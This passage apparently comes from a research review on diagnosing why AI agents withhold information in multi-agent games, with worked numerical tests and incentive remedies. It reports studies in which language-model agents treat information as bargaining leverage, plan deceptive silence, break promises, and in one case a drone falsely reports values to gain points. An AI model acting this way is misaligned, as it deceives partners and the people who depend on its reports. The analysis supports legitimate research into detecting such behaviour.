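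Automated requests may give agents too much to handle. The system asks the listed holders of each piece, and the number of holders grows as copies spread. We can roughly estimate the traffic from the published averages by multiplying tasks by messages per task, then using the response rate to divide the messages into requests and replies. By this estimate, o3-mini's agents sent information about 350 times per run with automated requests, compared with about 220 times at baseline, but completed a third as many tasks. Agents running o3 sent information about 440 times and completed 31 tasks, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's agents sent it about 310 times and completed 202. The averages vary a lot between runs, but o3 and o3-mini seem to have sent plenty of information that didn't lead to finished tasks.

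Unsubmitted tasks account for only part of the shortfall. If o3-mini's agents had submitted every task that was ready, their score would have risen from 17% to at least 28%, still far below the maximum. Occasional missed requests don't account for the rest either. If each request independently had a 76.5% chance of an answer, and the system repeated unanswered requests every round, all four pieces would arrive after 1.9 rounds on average instead of one, and the score would be about two-thirds of the maximum. Some tasks must have waited much longer, perhaps because an agent kept refusing or overlooking requests for the same piece.

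One result also counts against the idea that the agents had too many requests. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a small model that did poorly at baseline, reached 86.4% with automated requests, so if volume was the problem, it affected only certain models.

The game logs could help to distinguish overload from bargaining. Overloaded agents should miss more requests when more are waiting. Agents that bargain should answer more readily when the requester has just sent them something. An experimenter could also automate both requests and submission, and direct each request to a single holder, so that a low score would more clearly reflect a failure to send.

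GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 answered all requests in 10-round games, but only 55.4% and 66.5% in 20-round games with the same payoffs and instructions. Longer histories and fuller inboxes could explain the drop, but the agents could also have started bargaining as the game went on. The same comparison lists o3-mini's response rate in the standard 20-round game as 70.5% rather than 94.6%, though the number of tasks is identical. If the lower figure is correct, the share of requests o3-mini's agents answered didn't fall when the system automated the requests, so withholding is even less likely to explain the fall in its score.

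### Instructions, bonuses and hidden scores

Yadav and colleagues also tried three small changes to the game. The first gave agents explicit instructions to request what they needed, send what others requested, and submit as soon as they could. The second paid the sender a bonus of $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it shared. The third hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages, and the agent's own notes from earlier rounds. The table shows how the number of completed tasks changed from the baseline.

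| Model | Explicit instructions | Bonus for sharing | Hidden information |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | +82.6% | +190.7% | +22.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | +99.3% | +74.5% | +48.8% |
| o3-mini | +25.3% | +19.6% | +29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | +78.0% | +46.8% | +26.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | +64.4% | +20.3% | +113.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +5.9% | −4.7% | −15.0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.4% | +1.1% | +0.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +20.6% | +9.6% | +3.5% |

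The bonus for sharing nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 to 100 completed tasks. Yadav and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been unwilling to share until it had a reason to. However, its response rate rose only from 60.1% to 68.6%, while the share of ready tasks it submitted rose from 44.6% to 77.4%. Dividing completed tasks by that share gives about 77 ready tasks per run at baseline and 129 with the bonus. The number of ready tasks and the share submitted therefore each rose by about 70%, contributing about equally to the improvement. Since a bonus for sharing gives no direct reason to submit more tasks, it may have worked partly by making the agents' job clearer.

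The bonus was a sentence in the models' prompt, not something they were trained on, and it may have simply reminded them to send things. Explicit instructions, which did not change the payoffs, raised o3's output by 83% and helped GPT-5-mini more than the bonus did. A useful control would mention sharing just as prominently but offer no bonus for it.

Hiding information removed several things at once, so its effect is harder to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini more than doubled its output, but only from 12 tasks to 25. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance, since the results with hidden information varied widely between runs. Yadav and colleagues suggest that a table of rival revenues makes some models competitive. This is plausible, but the models may also have done better because they had less to read.

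Information about partners can reduce cooperation even when it is irrelevant to the task. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of nine to 25 agents from up to five model families. When agents could see each other's family labels, they preferred to deal with agents that shared their own label, and the success rate in strictly cooperative tasks fell from 96% to 81%. The groups divided in the same way when the labels were shuffled or replaced with arbitrary ones. The payoffs did not favour this, so the models probably had the preference before the experiment. The simplest remedy was to leave the labels out.

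### Reading the agents' private notes

The strongest evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately comes from its notes. Yadav and colleagues asked each agent to write down its "private thoughts" every round, and searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. Such phrases appeared in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini-2.5-Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. One of o3's agents wrote that a piece of information would be "a great bargaining chip", and market terms such as "trade" and "bargaining position" appeared 27 times per 1,000 words in o3's notes, compared with less than once in Gemini-2.5-Pro's.

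The contrast between models is large enough to show that o3 described the game as a negotiation, but it is less clear that the bargaining caused the withholding. The required format put the notes after the list of actions, so each agent explained its choices after making them. The notes may have influenced later rounds, because agents could reread them. But when the researchers hid the earlier notes along with the other information, o3 answered slightly fewer requests than before (51.2%), which doesn't suggest that the old notes caused the withholding.

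Some of the notes may also reflect a misunderstanding. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", but senders always keep their copies. If an agent believes it will lose what it sends, explaining the rules more clearly would help more than offering a bonus.

Yadav and colleagues count o3-mini among the uncooperative models, but its notes contained almost no language about withholding (0.1%). The runs behind that figure averaged 27 tasks, compared with 103 at baseline, so they must have differed from the baseline runs in some way. Still, these agents scored very low and wrote almost nothing about withholding.

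Notes that don't mention deception are also weak evidence that an agent is acting in good faith. *The Structure of Deception* (Shi, 2026), a master's thesis, tested nine models in one-shot games in which each agent had publicly promised an action. The models broke their promises in over half of the scenarios, usually without writing any reasoning about breaking them.

To test whether a written motive affects an agent's behaviour, an experimenter has to change the motive. For example, the experimenter can replace the agent's earlier notes about leverage with neutral ones of the same length, leave the rest of the prompt unchanged, and see whether the agent answers more requests. The experimenter can also ask for the plan before the action, which at least rules out an explanation made up afterwards.

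### Silence as a plan

In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues had agents write a private plan before they could send messages. Four agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, lived around a settlement that used one unit of food and one of water per round. Each agent saw only what happened in its own region. In each of ten rounds, after writing its plan, an agent could send a public and a private message, and then moved, gathered supplies, gave them to the settlement or stayed put. The prompts never mentioned deception, and agents didn't have to send anything.

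Only the agents' goals differed between conditions. In one condition, all four agents had to keep the settlement alive. In another, each had to end up with the most resources. In a mixed group, two agents had to protect the settlement, one had to visit every region and one had to compete for resources. Each condition had 50 games, for 6,000 agent-rounds in all. Another language model compared the agents' plans with their messages and counted a round as planned deception if the agent planned to mislead or withhold information and then did so as planned.

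| Goals | Messages per agent per round | Rounds with planned deception | Planned rounds with no deceptive message | Deceptive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All protect the settlement | 0.86 | 4.75% | 61.1% | 28.65% |
| Mixed | 0.74 | 10.15% | 85.2% | 19.31% |
| All compete | 0.41 | 24.65% | 92.9% | 21.65% |

Most planned deception therefore involved leaving things out, either by saying nothing or by sending a true but incomplete report. Agents planned to withhold information and did so in about 23% of all rounds when they competed, but in only 3% when they shared a goal (the product of the two middle columns). The goal was the only difference, so the conflict of interest stated in the prompt is the likely cause. Competing agents also handed over supplies about half as often as cooperative ones.

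Agents with a shared goal, by contrast, sent more messages, and more of those were deceptive by the study's definition, although their plans rarely mentioned any intention to deceive. That definition counts any report of something the agent hasn't seen itself as fabrication, even a true report passed on from another agent, so the 28.65% is not a rate of lying. It does show that checking messages and checking plans detect different things, because an agent that plans to stay silent sends no message to check, and one that sends a false report may not have planned to deceive.

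This is better evidence of motive than o3's notes, because the plans came first and varied with the goal. It still depends on what agents wrote about themselves and on another model's interpretation of it. An earlier keyword classifier was wrong in about 94% of the cases where it reported a planned deception. The study covers only one model and didn't test whether the withheld information would have helped anybody. Silence did little visible damage, since the settlement survived in every game where agents shared a goal and in 47 of the 50 where they competed.

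Requiring agents to speak may only change the form of the deception. In *When Agents Lie*, by several of the same researchers, agents playing repeated games had to announce an action before choosing one. Agents that broke their word had usually planned to. In the games with the most deception, the agent's private plan already included breaking the announcement in more than 90% of these cases. The two studies used different models and games, so they aren't a controlled comparison, but an experimenter who forces a silent agent to report should still check the reports against the facts.

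### When agents also earn for themselves

The clearest example of false reporting within a team comes from a relay experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. Two simulated drones explore a grid whose cells are worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. The first drone sees the whole map, and the second knows only what the first passes on. In each round, a coordinator names four target cells and the first drone reports their values to the second. The second drone picks one of these cells, and then the first picks from the rest. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

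Of 128 reported values, 72 were false, and all eight runs included false reports. Most often, the first drone reported a 2 as a 1, or a 1 as a 2. In one round, the true values were 0, 1, 2 and −1. The first drone reported the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 0. Its partner took the cell worth 1, and the first drone took the one worth 2.

The team scored 3 in that round, as it would have with honest reports, because the drones would have taken the same two cells in the opposite order. The lie moved a point from one drone to the other. This is consistent with the drones' instructions to look after their own scores once the team's was safe. A designer who checked only the team's total would not notice the problem, at least until the second drone acted on a false value in a way that affected the team's score.

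The experiment counts every wrong value and doesn't separate deliberate lies from mistakes. Some of the false reports don't look useful to the drone that made them. In another round, the drone reported a cell worth −1 as a 1, which could have misled its partner and lowered the team's score. Repeating the runs without the second instruction would show how many of the false reports came from the drone's interest in its own score.

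In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, Galanis (2026) studied agents with no team score. Three traders received private signals about a yes-or-no question and traded a security that paid 1 if the answer was yes. They could post public comments and leave private notes for themselves. In 99% of markets, the agents on average hoarded information, according to a measure based on how much shorter their comments were than their notes. That measure alone is weak evidence of hoarding, because anyone's working notes are likely to be longer than their public remarks.

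Traders became more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even in markets that ran for all nine rounds. They didn't become more open at their own last trade, when openness could no longer reduce their profit. Galanis concludes that the agents couldn't plan ahead. They seem to have had some idea that secrecy can be profitable, but not to have worked out when. So it is hard to tell how much of their silence was unwillingness and how much was poor reasoning, and a single agent can show both.

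When Galanis repeated the markets with newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro), prices reflected the traders' combined information more often than before in the three easier versions, but not in the hardest.

An agent may also fail to share information because it never acquired it. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) introduces a game in which getting information for another agent leaves the agent itself worse off. It separately measures whether the agent acquires the information, whether it passes it on, and whether the partner uses it. A test that looked only at messages would not distinguish an agent that avoided getting the information from one that withheld it.

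### When more information doesn't help

Agents that share everything can still do badly together. In the negotiation game of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, two agents buy from a common pool of resources to complete private projects. Each sends up to five messages, then both place their orders at the same time. If their combined orders exceed the supply of any resource, neither earns anything. The study used only problems that each model could solve alone when it saw both sets of projects, but pairs of agents often missed the best joint result.

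To test whether missing information was the reason, the researchers put both sets of projects in both agents' prompts. This is the language-model version of the forced condition. In 120 such games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini, the pair's joint reward rose from 79.6% to 85.3% of the maximum, and excessive orders became less common. But the share of rounds with the best possible result did not improve, going from 52.9% to 50.0%.

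The agents still failed to form a good plan and keep to it. When they could see everything, they settled on a plan early. If that plan was poor but workable, they repeated it unchanged 46.7% of the time, up from 23.1%. They also went back on agreements about as often as before. In some games, an agent proposed a division, its partner accepted, and the agent then calculated a new order without referring to its own proposal. Someone who saw only the scores might suspect that these agents were hiding something.

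Full disclosure can even reduce the gains that agents achieve. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) varied how much agents knew about each other's preferences, values and costs when trading several resources. With full instead of coarse information, agents running GPT-6 Sol fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the possible gains, while those running GPT-6 Luna, a model from the same late-2026 family, rose from 68.9% to 79.0%. As with assistants that help a partner by hiding options, an experimenter can't assume that an agent which says less is hurting the team, and has to measure the effect for the model in use. The rankings of Yadav and colleagues also need to be checked for the model in use, since the models they tested all date from 2025.

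### Training language models to pool what they know

Some tests give no agent all the facts, so the agents must combine what they know. HiddenBench, for example, is based on a design that psychologists have used with human groups since 1985. The facts that all members have point to a wrong answer, and the group can find the right one only if members mention what they know privately. The members share the same goal, so none has a motive to conceal anything. Groups of language models do much worse than a single model that sees all the facts. *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* (2026) also finds that current agents don't reliably combine scattered observations, and argues that they need to recognise how uncertain they and their partners are.

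*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* tested whether reinforcement learning can improve communication between agents. Two to four copies of a small model had to choose the best of four options, each rated −1, 0 or 1 on five attributes. Each agent saw only some of the ratings. One version of training rewarded the agents for the team's final result. The other rewarded each message by how much it helped teammates identify the right option, and also rewarded agents for asking useful questions and using what they heard.

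The second scheme needed safeguards. An invented rating can point to the right answer by luck, so agents earned nothing for statements they had no evidence for and lost reward for making them up. A true rating can also mislead temporarily, as when the best option's one bad score is reported before its good ones. Agents who reported a true rating therefore lost only the small penalty applied to every statement.

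The researchers then tested the models on tasks they had not trained on, including HiddenBench:

| Model | HiddenBench score before training | After training on team results | After training on information rewards | Private facts disclosed, before → after information rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 68.5% → 74.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.6% | 66.5% | 71.9% | 24.5% → 33.9% |
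| Gemma-3-4B | 33.9% | 41.2% | 40.0% | 9.9% → 15.3% |

Rewarding the team's result gave the two Qwen models only small gains, within the variation between test runs. These agents shared a language and a payoff, so the problem is probably credit assignment, as with the agents that never learned to leave a key for their partner. Scoring each message worked better for both Qwen models, though not for Gemma-3-4B on this test.

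Even after training on information rewards, Qwen3-8B agents left out about a quarter of their private facts. A language model that reviewed conversations from three of the tests found withholding in 18.7% of them, compared with 18.5% before training. Disclosure can rise without changing that figure if agents mention more facts but still leave out one that matters. More disclosure also doesn't guarantee better decisions. Before training, Qwen3-4B agents scored as well as Qwen3-8B agents while disclosing about a third as many of their private facts.

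## A diagnosis worked through with numbers

Most of the tests leave at least two possible explanations when used alone, so an experimenter has to combine them. The following example shows how, using two invented pairs of warehouse robots and invented figures. In each pair, the speaker can see which aisles have orders waiting, and the listener has to choose an aisle without seeing the orders. The robots can send each other symbols without penalty, but each speaker sends the same symbol whatever it sees, so the two message logs look alike. Both pairs trained on this task from random weights.

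The experimenter starts by comparing average rewards per round with the channel closed and with the speaker's observation forced through to the listener:

| | Closed (speaker, listener) | Forced (speaker, listener) | Change for speaker | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one | 8, 1 | 6, 7 | −2 | +4 |
| Pair two | 5, 5 | 8, 8 | +3 | +6 |

Both pairs earn the same reward whether the ordinary channel is open or closed, so the listeners are missing information worth 6 points a round in pair one and 3 in pair two. If forcing the information through had not changed a listener's reward, the test would have given no sign that its partner was withholding anything useful. If it had lowered both robots' rewards, their silence would probably have been benefiting them both.

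The next test depends on how sharing affects the speaker's own reward. Pair one's speaker loses reward by sharing, so the experimenter should find out whether it would talk if talking raised its reward. Pair two's speaker would gain reward by sharing, so the experimenter should look for whatever stops it from learning to talk.

The payoffs alone don't show whether a speaker is withholding information or never found a code. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* defines withholding as strategic if, compared with truthful reporting, it raises the agent's own expected reward without raising the system's. Pair one's silence fits that definition, since the speaker earns 8 instead of 6 while the total falls from 13 to 9. But a speaker that had never found a code would also fit it if the payoffs were the same.

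### Pair one: a speaker that can talk

The experimenter replaces the symbols with a mask that lets each robot show or hide what it sees, then retrains the pair. The speaker reveals its observation in 2% of rounds. Its partner, which sees some things the speaker can't, reveals its own in 96%.

The partner's rate shows that the mask works and that this kind of learner can use it. If the speaker had also revealed nearly everything, the problem would have been with the symbols. If both robots had stayed near 2%, the mask might have been faulty, or both robots might have stood to lose by revealing information.

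A low rate could still be an accident of training, for example if the speaker's mask output got stuck early. The payoff-change test checks for this by making disclosure more rewarding than hiding. The experimenter has the listener transfer 3 points to the speaker each time the speaker opens its mask, then retrains the agents. The speaker now earns 6 + 3 = 9 by revealing and 8 by hiding. The listener keeps 7 − 3 = 4, still better than 1. The speaker's rate rises to 94%, so its mask wasn't stuck, and it was probably hiding because of the original payoffs. If the rate had stayed at 2%, poor exploration would have been a better explanation than concealment.

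A speaker that starts talking when paid to may previously have been losing by talking, or it may have been indifferent. Varying the size of the payment can distinguish these cases. Pair one's speaker loses 2 points by revealing, so a payment of 1 for revealing should leave it silent (7 points for revealing against 8 for hiding), whereas an indifferent speaker should start to talk. A useful control is to pay the speaker 3 points whether or not it reveals anything. It would then earn 11 by hiding and 9 by revealing, so it should keep hiding. If it opens its mask anyway, something other than the reward for disclosure has changed its behaviour.

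The experimenter could also give the speaker a fixed share c of everything the listener earns. The speaker then earns 8 + c by hiding and 6 + 7c by revealing, so revealing pays when

c > (8 − 6) / (7 − 1) = 1/3.

*Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) derives this threshold for a sender that advises a receiver on what to do. Below the threshold, the sender does best by giving just enough useful advice to keep the receiver following it, and above the threshold, by giving the receiver the best advice every time. The sender commits to a policy at the start of each episode, so the result doesn't carry over to cheap talk, where a speaker can change its message after seeing the facts. The result suits the mask better, because the mask can hide an observation but can't falsify it.

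### Pair two: a speaker that never learned how

For pair two, the experimenter keeps the original symbols. These have no fixed meaning, so a program can't recognise a disclosure and reward it. Instead, the listener gives the speaker whatever it earns above 5, up to 3 points, but the speaker stays silent.

This is expected if the robots have never found a code, because a larger reward for informing the listener can't help while the listener ignores every symbol. If the larger reward had made the speaker communicate, the experimenter would have had to recheck the figures from the forced run. The speaker might, for example, lose reward by sharing information with the listener it trained with, even though it gained in the forced run.

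The experimenter then pairs the speaker with a competent listener whose policy is frozen. The speaker begins to send different symbols for different aisles, and its reward rises from 5 towards 8. Its payoffs are the same as before, so it can evidently see the orders, use the channel and gain from doing so. It failed to communicate earlier because its listener did not respond.

If the speaker had instead sent misleading symbols, that would have suggested a motive to conceal. Continued silence would have suggested that it couldn't see the orders or had stopped trying other symbols.

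### What each explanation predicts

| Explanation | Forced disclosure | Masked channel | Payment for informing | Competent listener | Selectivity | Retraining from random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Speaker loses | Stays masked | Talks once the payment exceeds its loss | Stays silent or misleads | Talks when it gains | Silent again |
| Failure to learn | Both gain | Opens the mask | Little change | Starts to inform | Silent throughout | Usually silent again |
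| Silence that serves both | Total falls, counting the cost of messages | Opens only when worth the cost | Talks more, but the total falls | Talks only when worth the cost | Talks when the pair gains | Silent again |
| Carried-over habit | Both gain | Opens after a delay | Talks after a delay, paid or not | Informs after a delay | Silent throughout at first | Talks |

Failure to learn and carried-over habit predict similar results in most columns. Retraining from random weights distinguishes them because it removes anything the speaker learned on an earlier task. Neither warehouse pair was trained on an earlier task, so carried-over habit can't explain their silence.

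### Whether the speaker talks when talking pays

The selectivity test, which needs no retraining, compares the speaker's behavior in rounds where informing the listener would raise the speaker's reward with its behavior in rounds where doing so would lower it. A speaker that is concealing information communicates only in the first kind of round, while one that never learned a signal is silent in both.

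In pair one, it can show whether the speaker's few disclosures are random. Suppose the speaker disclosed in 40 of 2,000 rounds, which gives the 2%. In 50 of those 2,000 rounds, the robots were about to meet in a narrow corridor, and the speaker could save time by showing its partner a better aisle. If the disclosures were random, about one of the 40 would fall in those 50 rounds. If 36 fall there, the speaker discloses in 72% of the rounds where doing so saves it time and in 0.2% of the others.

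The predators that Singh and colleagues trained to compete behaved much like this, transmitting mostly before they reached the prey. Sreenivas and Larson found a related pattern across training runs, in a game where a receiver collected apples and its sender often preferred diamonds. The sender mostly recommended actions that suited itself when the receiver could see about a tenth of the grid. It gave better advice when the receiver could see about half and so depended less on the sender, as long as their interests weren't too different.

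A speaker that has learned only part of a code can look as if it is choosing when to stay silent. In Treasure Hunt, for example, many agents learned to report on only one tunnel, although they had no reason to hide the others. The experimenter should therefore compare rounds in which the speaker sees the same thing but has different amounts to gain. A speaker may also choose silence because it serves both parties. To distinguish this from concealment, the experimenter needs rounds in which talking would hurt the speaker but benefit the pair, since a concealer stays silent in those rounds.

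### When a test changes the incentives

The payment in pair two gives the speaker more reason to talk, but it also removes the listener's reason to learn the symbols. The listener hands over everything it earns above 5, so it ends up with 5 whether or not it can read them. It would be better for the experimenter to pay the speaker from outside the pair. Pair one doesn't have this problem, because the listener pays whenever the mask opens and so still gains by using what it sees.

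Noukhovitch and colleagues also changed more than one incentive when they altered the negotiation game. Under their new rule, the game ended only when an agent repeated its partner's last offer. This made it harder for the first mover to exploit a partner that accepted anything. It also made deals hard to reach without knowing what the partner had offered. The agents then learned to communicate even with free symbols, but we can't tell from that result how much of the change came from removing the first mover's advantage and how much from making messages more useful to both agents.

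A test can change the task even if it leaves the payoffs unchanged. This may have happened with o3-mini when Yadav and colleagues automated its agents' requests.

A payment may also fail to make an agent reveal information it is concealing. In one of Sreenivas and Larson's games, a professor recommends students to a recruiter. A third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 by hiring a strong student and loses 1 by hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. If the professor honestly recommends only the strong students, both earn an average of 1/3 per student. If the professor also recommends half the weak ones, the recruiter breaks even by following the advice, and the professor earns 2/3.

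With a share c of the recruiter's reward, honesty would bring the professor 1/3 + c/3, which exceeds 2/3 only if c is above 1, so no possible share makes honesty more rewarding. When learning agents played this game, allowing reward sharing hardly changed the professor's recommendations, and its average reward went from 0.54 to 0.55. This result doesn't show that the professor couldn't communicate, so it is important to calculate the required share before running the test.

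### When there are two causes

Suppose a third pair has the payoffs of pair one and has also never found a code. If the experimenter runs the payment and competent-listener tests both separately and together, the speaker might inform its partner this often (again, the figures are invented):

| | Original listener | Competent listener |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | 0% | 3% |
| Speaker receives half the listener's reward | 2% | 91% |

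Extra reward for the speaker does little on its own because the listener ignores the symbols, and a competent listener doesn't help much either if the speaker still loses reward by informing it. Someone who tested these changes only separately might conclude that neither motive nor learning was the problem, when both were.

Pair one could also have both problems. Its speaker reached 94% with a mask, which requires no code. To test whether the robots also need help with the symbols, the experimenter should restore the symbols and keep rewarding disclosure. If the speaker falls silent again, the reward has removed its motive to conceal but the pair still lacks a code.

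Language models can also have more than one problem. Yadav and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1-mini fell short both when the system made the models' requests and when it answered them.

### When concealment turns into inability

A speaker that begins by concealing information may eventually lose the ability to share it. This follows from how training works, though no experiment seems to have tested it directly.

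Suppose pair one had a code early in training, but the speaker abandoned it because talking lowered its reward, and the listener now receives only one symbol. Nothing in the listener's reward preserves its responses to the other symbols, so they may fade as the network learns other things. If the strength of those responses, r, shrinks by 1% every thousand updates, it falls from 0.8 to about 0.04 after 300,000 updates. Even if a designer then makes sharing worthwhile, the speaker would need more than a thousand trials of each symbol to distinguish the difference in reward from chance, and by then it may hardly ever send the unused symbols.

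Tests at this stage would point to a failure to learn, which is why the robots are silent now but not why they first fell silent. If the pair were taught a new code under the old payoffs, the speaker would probably abandon it again.

To find out what happened, the experimenter can measure the mutual information between messages and observations in saved copies of the robots from earlier in training. If it rose and then fell, the pair once had a code, just as the food-hiding robots' lights once revealed the food. The experimenter can then check whether the speaker's reward rose as the speaker stopped using the code. If the mutual information was always near zero, the pair probably never had a code.

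### How many training runs

Suppose the experimenter repeats the competent-listener test on pair two in five independent training runs, and the speaker starts to talk in four. The observed rate is 80%, but the true rate could be quite different. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of true rates that fit the result at 95% confidence. If p is the observed rate, n the number of runs and z = 1.96, the range is

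( p + z²/2n ± z √[ p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ] ) / ( 1 + z²/n ).

- With 4 successes in 5 runs: (1.184 ± 0.520) / 1.768, or 38% to 96%.
- With 16 successes in 20 runs: (0.896 ± 0.200) / 1.192, or 58% to 92%.

The experimenter also has to compare this rate with the rate for the original listener. The speaker might talk in one of five runs with the original listener and four of five with the competent one. Even if the choice of listener made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about 21% of the time. If the counts were 4 of 20 and 16 of 20, that probability would be about 0.04%. Twenty runs per condition are therefore enough for a difference this large. If the true rates were 40% and 60%, the experimenter would need about 95 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

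Long tests of one trained robot don't replace additional training runs. Ten thousand rounds can measure one speaker's disclosure rate very accurately, but they don't show whether another speaker trained the same way would behave similarly. More test rounds are still useful for comparing systems that have already been trained. In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on reinforcement learning for language models, Verma (2026) reports that the ranking in one evaluation changed when the number of samples grew from 36 to 500.

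The 2017 paper *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* shows how much training runs can vary. It reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the random seed. When the researchers split the runs into two groups of five, the groups differed significantly (p = 0.0016). The p-value is probably too low, because the test compared whole training curves, whose points aren't independent. Even so, comparing five runs with five others could easily have suggested an effect where none existed.

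*How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number of runs for comparing average rewards. In *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, some comparisons between algorithms needed more than 100 seeds per algorithm and task to reach the intended level of confidence.

A supply-chain experiment shows why this matters for diagnosing silence. In *Sharing is caring*, Wang, Wang and Sobey (2026) trained a factory agent and a retailer agent ten times under each of four conditions: the factory sent nothing, reported its true stock, sent a false figure, or chose among these options. When customer demand was low, true reports helped both agents considerably. When demand was high and each agent was also penalized for its partner's shortages, the factory earned 1,653 by sending nothing, 1,636 with true reports and 1,719 with false ones.

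The false figure was a random number between zero and the factory's capacity, so it gave the retailer no more information about the stock than silence did, even though the result looks like a reason for the factory to lie. Yet lying and silence differed by 66 points, while true reports and silence differed by only 17. Either the training runs varied a lot, or receiving a changing number affected the retailer even though the number meant nothing. An experimenter can guard against both possibilities by adding a condition with random messages and comparing it with the closed channel. If forced disclosure changes a robot's reward by no more than random messages do, the change is too small to show who gains from silence.

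## Getting a silent agent to share

The right remedy depends on why the speaker is silent. If silence benefits both agents, no remedy is needed. If it is a habit from an earlier task, retraining from random weights should remove it. If the speaker is concealing information, the designer should change its incentive, and if the pair never found a code, the designer should help them learn one.

### Aligning what training rewards

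The most direct way to stop a speaker from concealing information is to let it benefit when its partner does. In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007) tested this in the arena with food and poison where other robots learned to hide their food. A robot that attracted others to the food again risked being pushed away from it. Each colony had either ten clones or ten unrelated robots. The parents of the next generation were either the best-scoring 20% of individual robots or all the robots in the best-scoring 20% of colonies. The researchers ran each combination 20 times and compared it with control runs in which the blue lights were disabled.

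| Colony | Parents chosen by | Colony's score with working lights |
|---|---|---|
| Clones | Colony score | Higher than without |
| Clones | Individual score | Higher than without |
| Unrelated | Colony score | Higher than without |
| Unrelated | Individual score | Lower than without |

Either using colonies of clones or selecting by colony score was enough to get the robots to signal at the food. A signal there helps the rest of the colony, so the genes behind it can spread if the other robots carry the same genes or if colonies are selected as a whole. When neither condition held, the robots tended to light up far from the food. In 17 of the 20 runs, other robots were still attracted to blue light, so the signal misled them.

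Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, tested intermediate levels of relatedness. They used groups of eight robots, with room for six at the food, and always selected parents by individual score. Relatedness, the probability that a robot receiving a signal was a clone of the sender, was 0, 0.25, 0.54, 0.75 or 1, with 30 runs at each level. As relatedness increased, the direction of the blue light predicted the direction of the food better (correlation with relatedness 0.58) and the robots scored higher (0.64). Among robots that couldn't see blue light, relatedness had no significant effect on the score, so the signals probably account for the improvement. Scores did not differ significantly between relatedness of 0.75 and 1, which suggests that the robots' interests don't have to coincide completely.

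Biologists have a rule for how much alignment is enough. According to Hamilton's rule, a helpful behaviour spreads when

rb − c > 0,

where c is what the helper loses, b is what the recipient gains and r is their relatedness. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that altruism in simulated foraging robots did depend on these three quantities. In the first pair of warehouse robots, the speaker loses 2 by sharing and the listener gains 6, so r must exceed 1/3. This is also the share of the listener's reward at which sharing began to pay that speaker.

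In reinforcement learning, giving an agent a share in another agent's reward is closer to genetic relatedness than giving both agents the same network weights. Evolution scores a whole genome, so a gene benefits from the success of any of its copies. REINFORCE credits each message with the reward of the agent that sent it, so agents with shared weights but separate rewards can still learn to conceal information. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, the prey shared weights with its predators and still learned to hide from them.

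A shared reward makes it harder to tell which agent earned it. When the lights were disabled, unrelated robots selected by colony score did worst of the four groups, which Floreano and colleagues attribute to less efficient selection. A weak robot in a good colony was as likely to become a parent as a strong one. If the scores of ten robots vary independently, their total is about 3.2 times as noisy as one robot's score, so detecting the same improvement by one robot takes about ten times as many trials. With two agents it takes only twice as many, so this is much less of a problem in a pair than in a large team. Sharing rewards also leaves an agent open to exploitation by a selfish partner, as happened to the reward-sharing language models in Trust-and-Split.

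Aligned agents may also settle on a poor code. In 12 of the 20 runs with cloned robots selected by colony score, the robots lit up near the food and scored 259.6 on average. In the other eight runs, they lit up near the poison as a warning and averaged 197.0. None of these colonies switched codes in the last 200 generations, because changing either the signal or the response alone would have made things worse.

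### Threatening to stop sharing in return

If the designer can't change the rewards, repeated meetings may give a speaker a reason to share. *Dynamic Information Sharing and Punishment Strategies* (Ntemos, Pikramenos and Kalouptsidis, 2021) studies two agents that use separate, unreliable sensors to track a randomly changing state, such as whether a road is icy. In every round, both agents decide at the same time whether to send each other their latest reading. Sending carries a penalty c, and the receiver's gain is how much the reading reduces its uncertainty about the state.

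Sending a message never improves an agent's own estimate, so in a single round it does best to stay silent, whatever its partner does. If both agents know which round is the last, neither will share in it. Nothing an agent does in the second-to-last round can then affect the last one, so neither shares in that round either. The same reasoning (backward induction) applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Ntemos and colleagues prove that when the game has a known end, no equilibrium includes any sharing, however long the game is.

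Without a known end, an agent can threaten to stop. Under a strategy called grim trigger, it shares in the first round and continues until either agent fails to share, after which it never shares again. Suppose each reading is worth g to its receiver, and the next round counts δ times as much as the present one. An agent that always shares earns g − c per round, or (g − c)/(1 − δ) in total. One that stops now still gets its partner's reading this time, worth g, and nothing afterwards. Sharing is at least as good when

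(g − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ g, or δ ≥ c/g.

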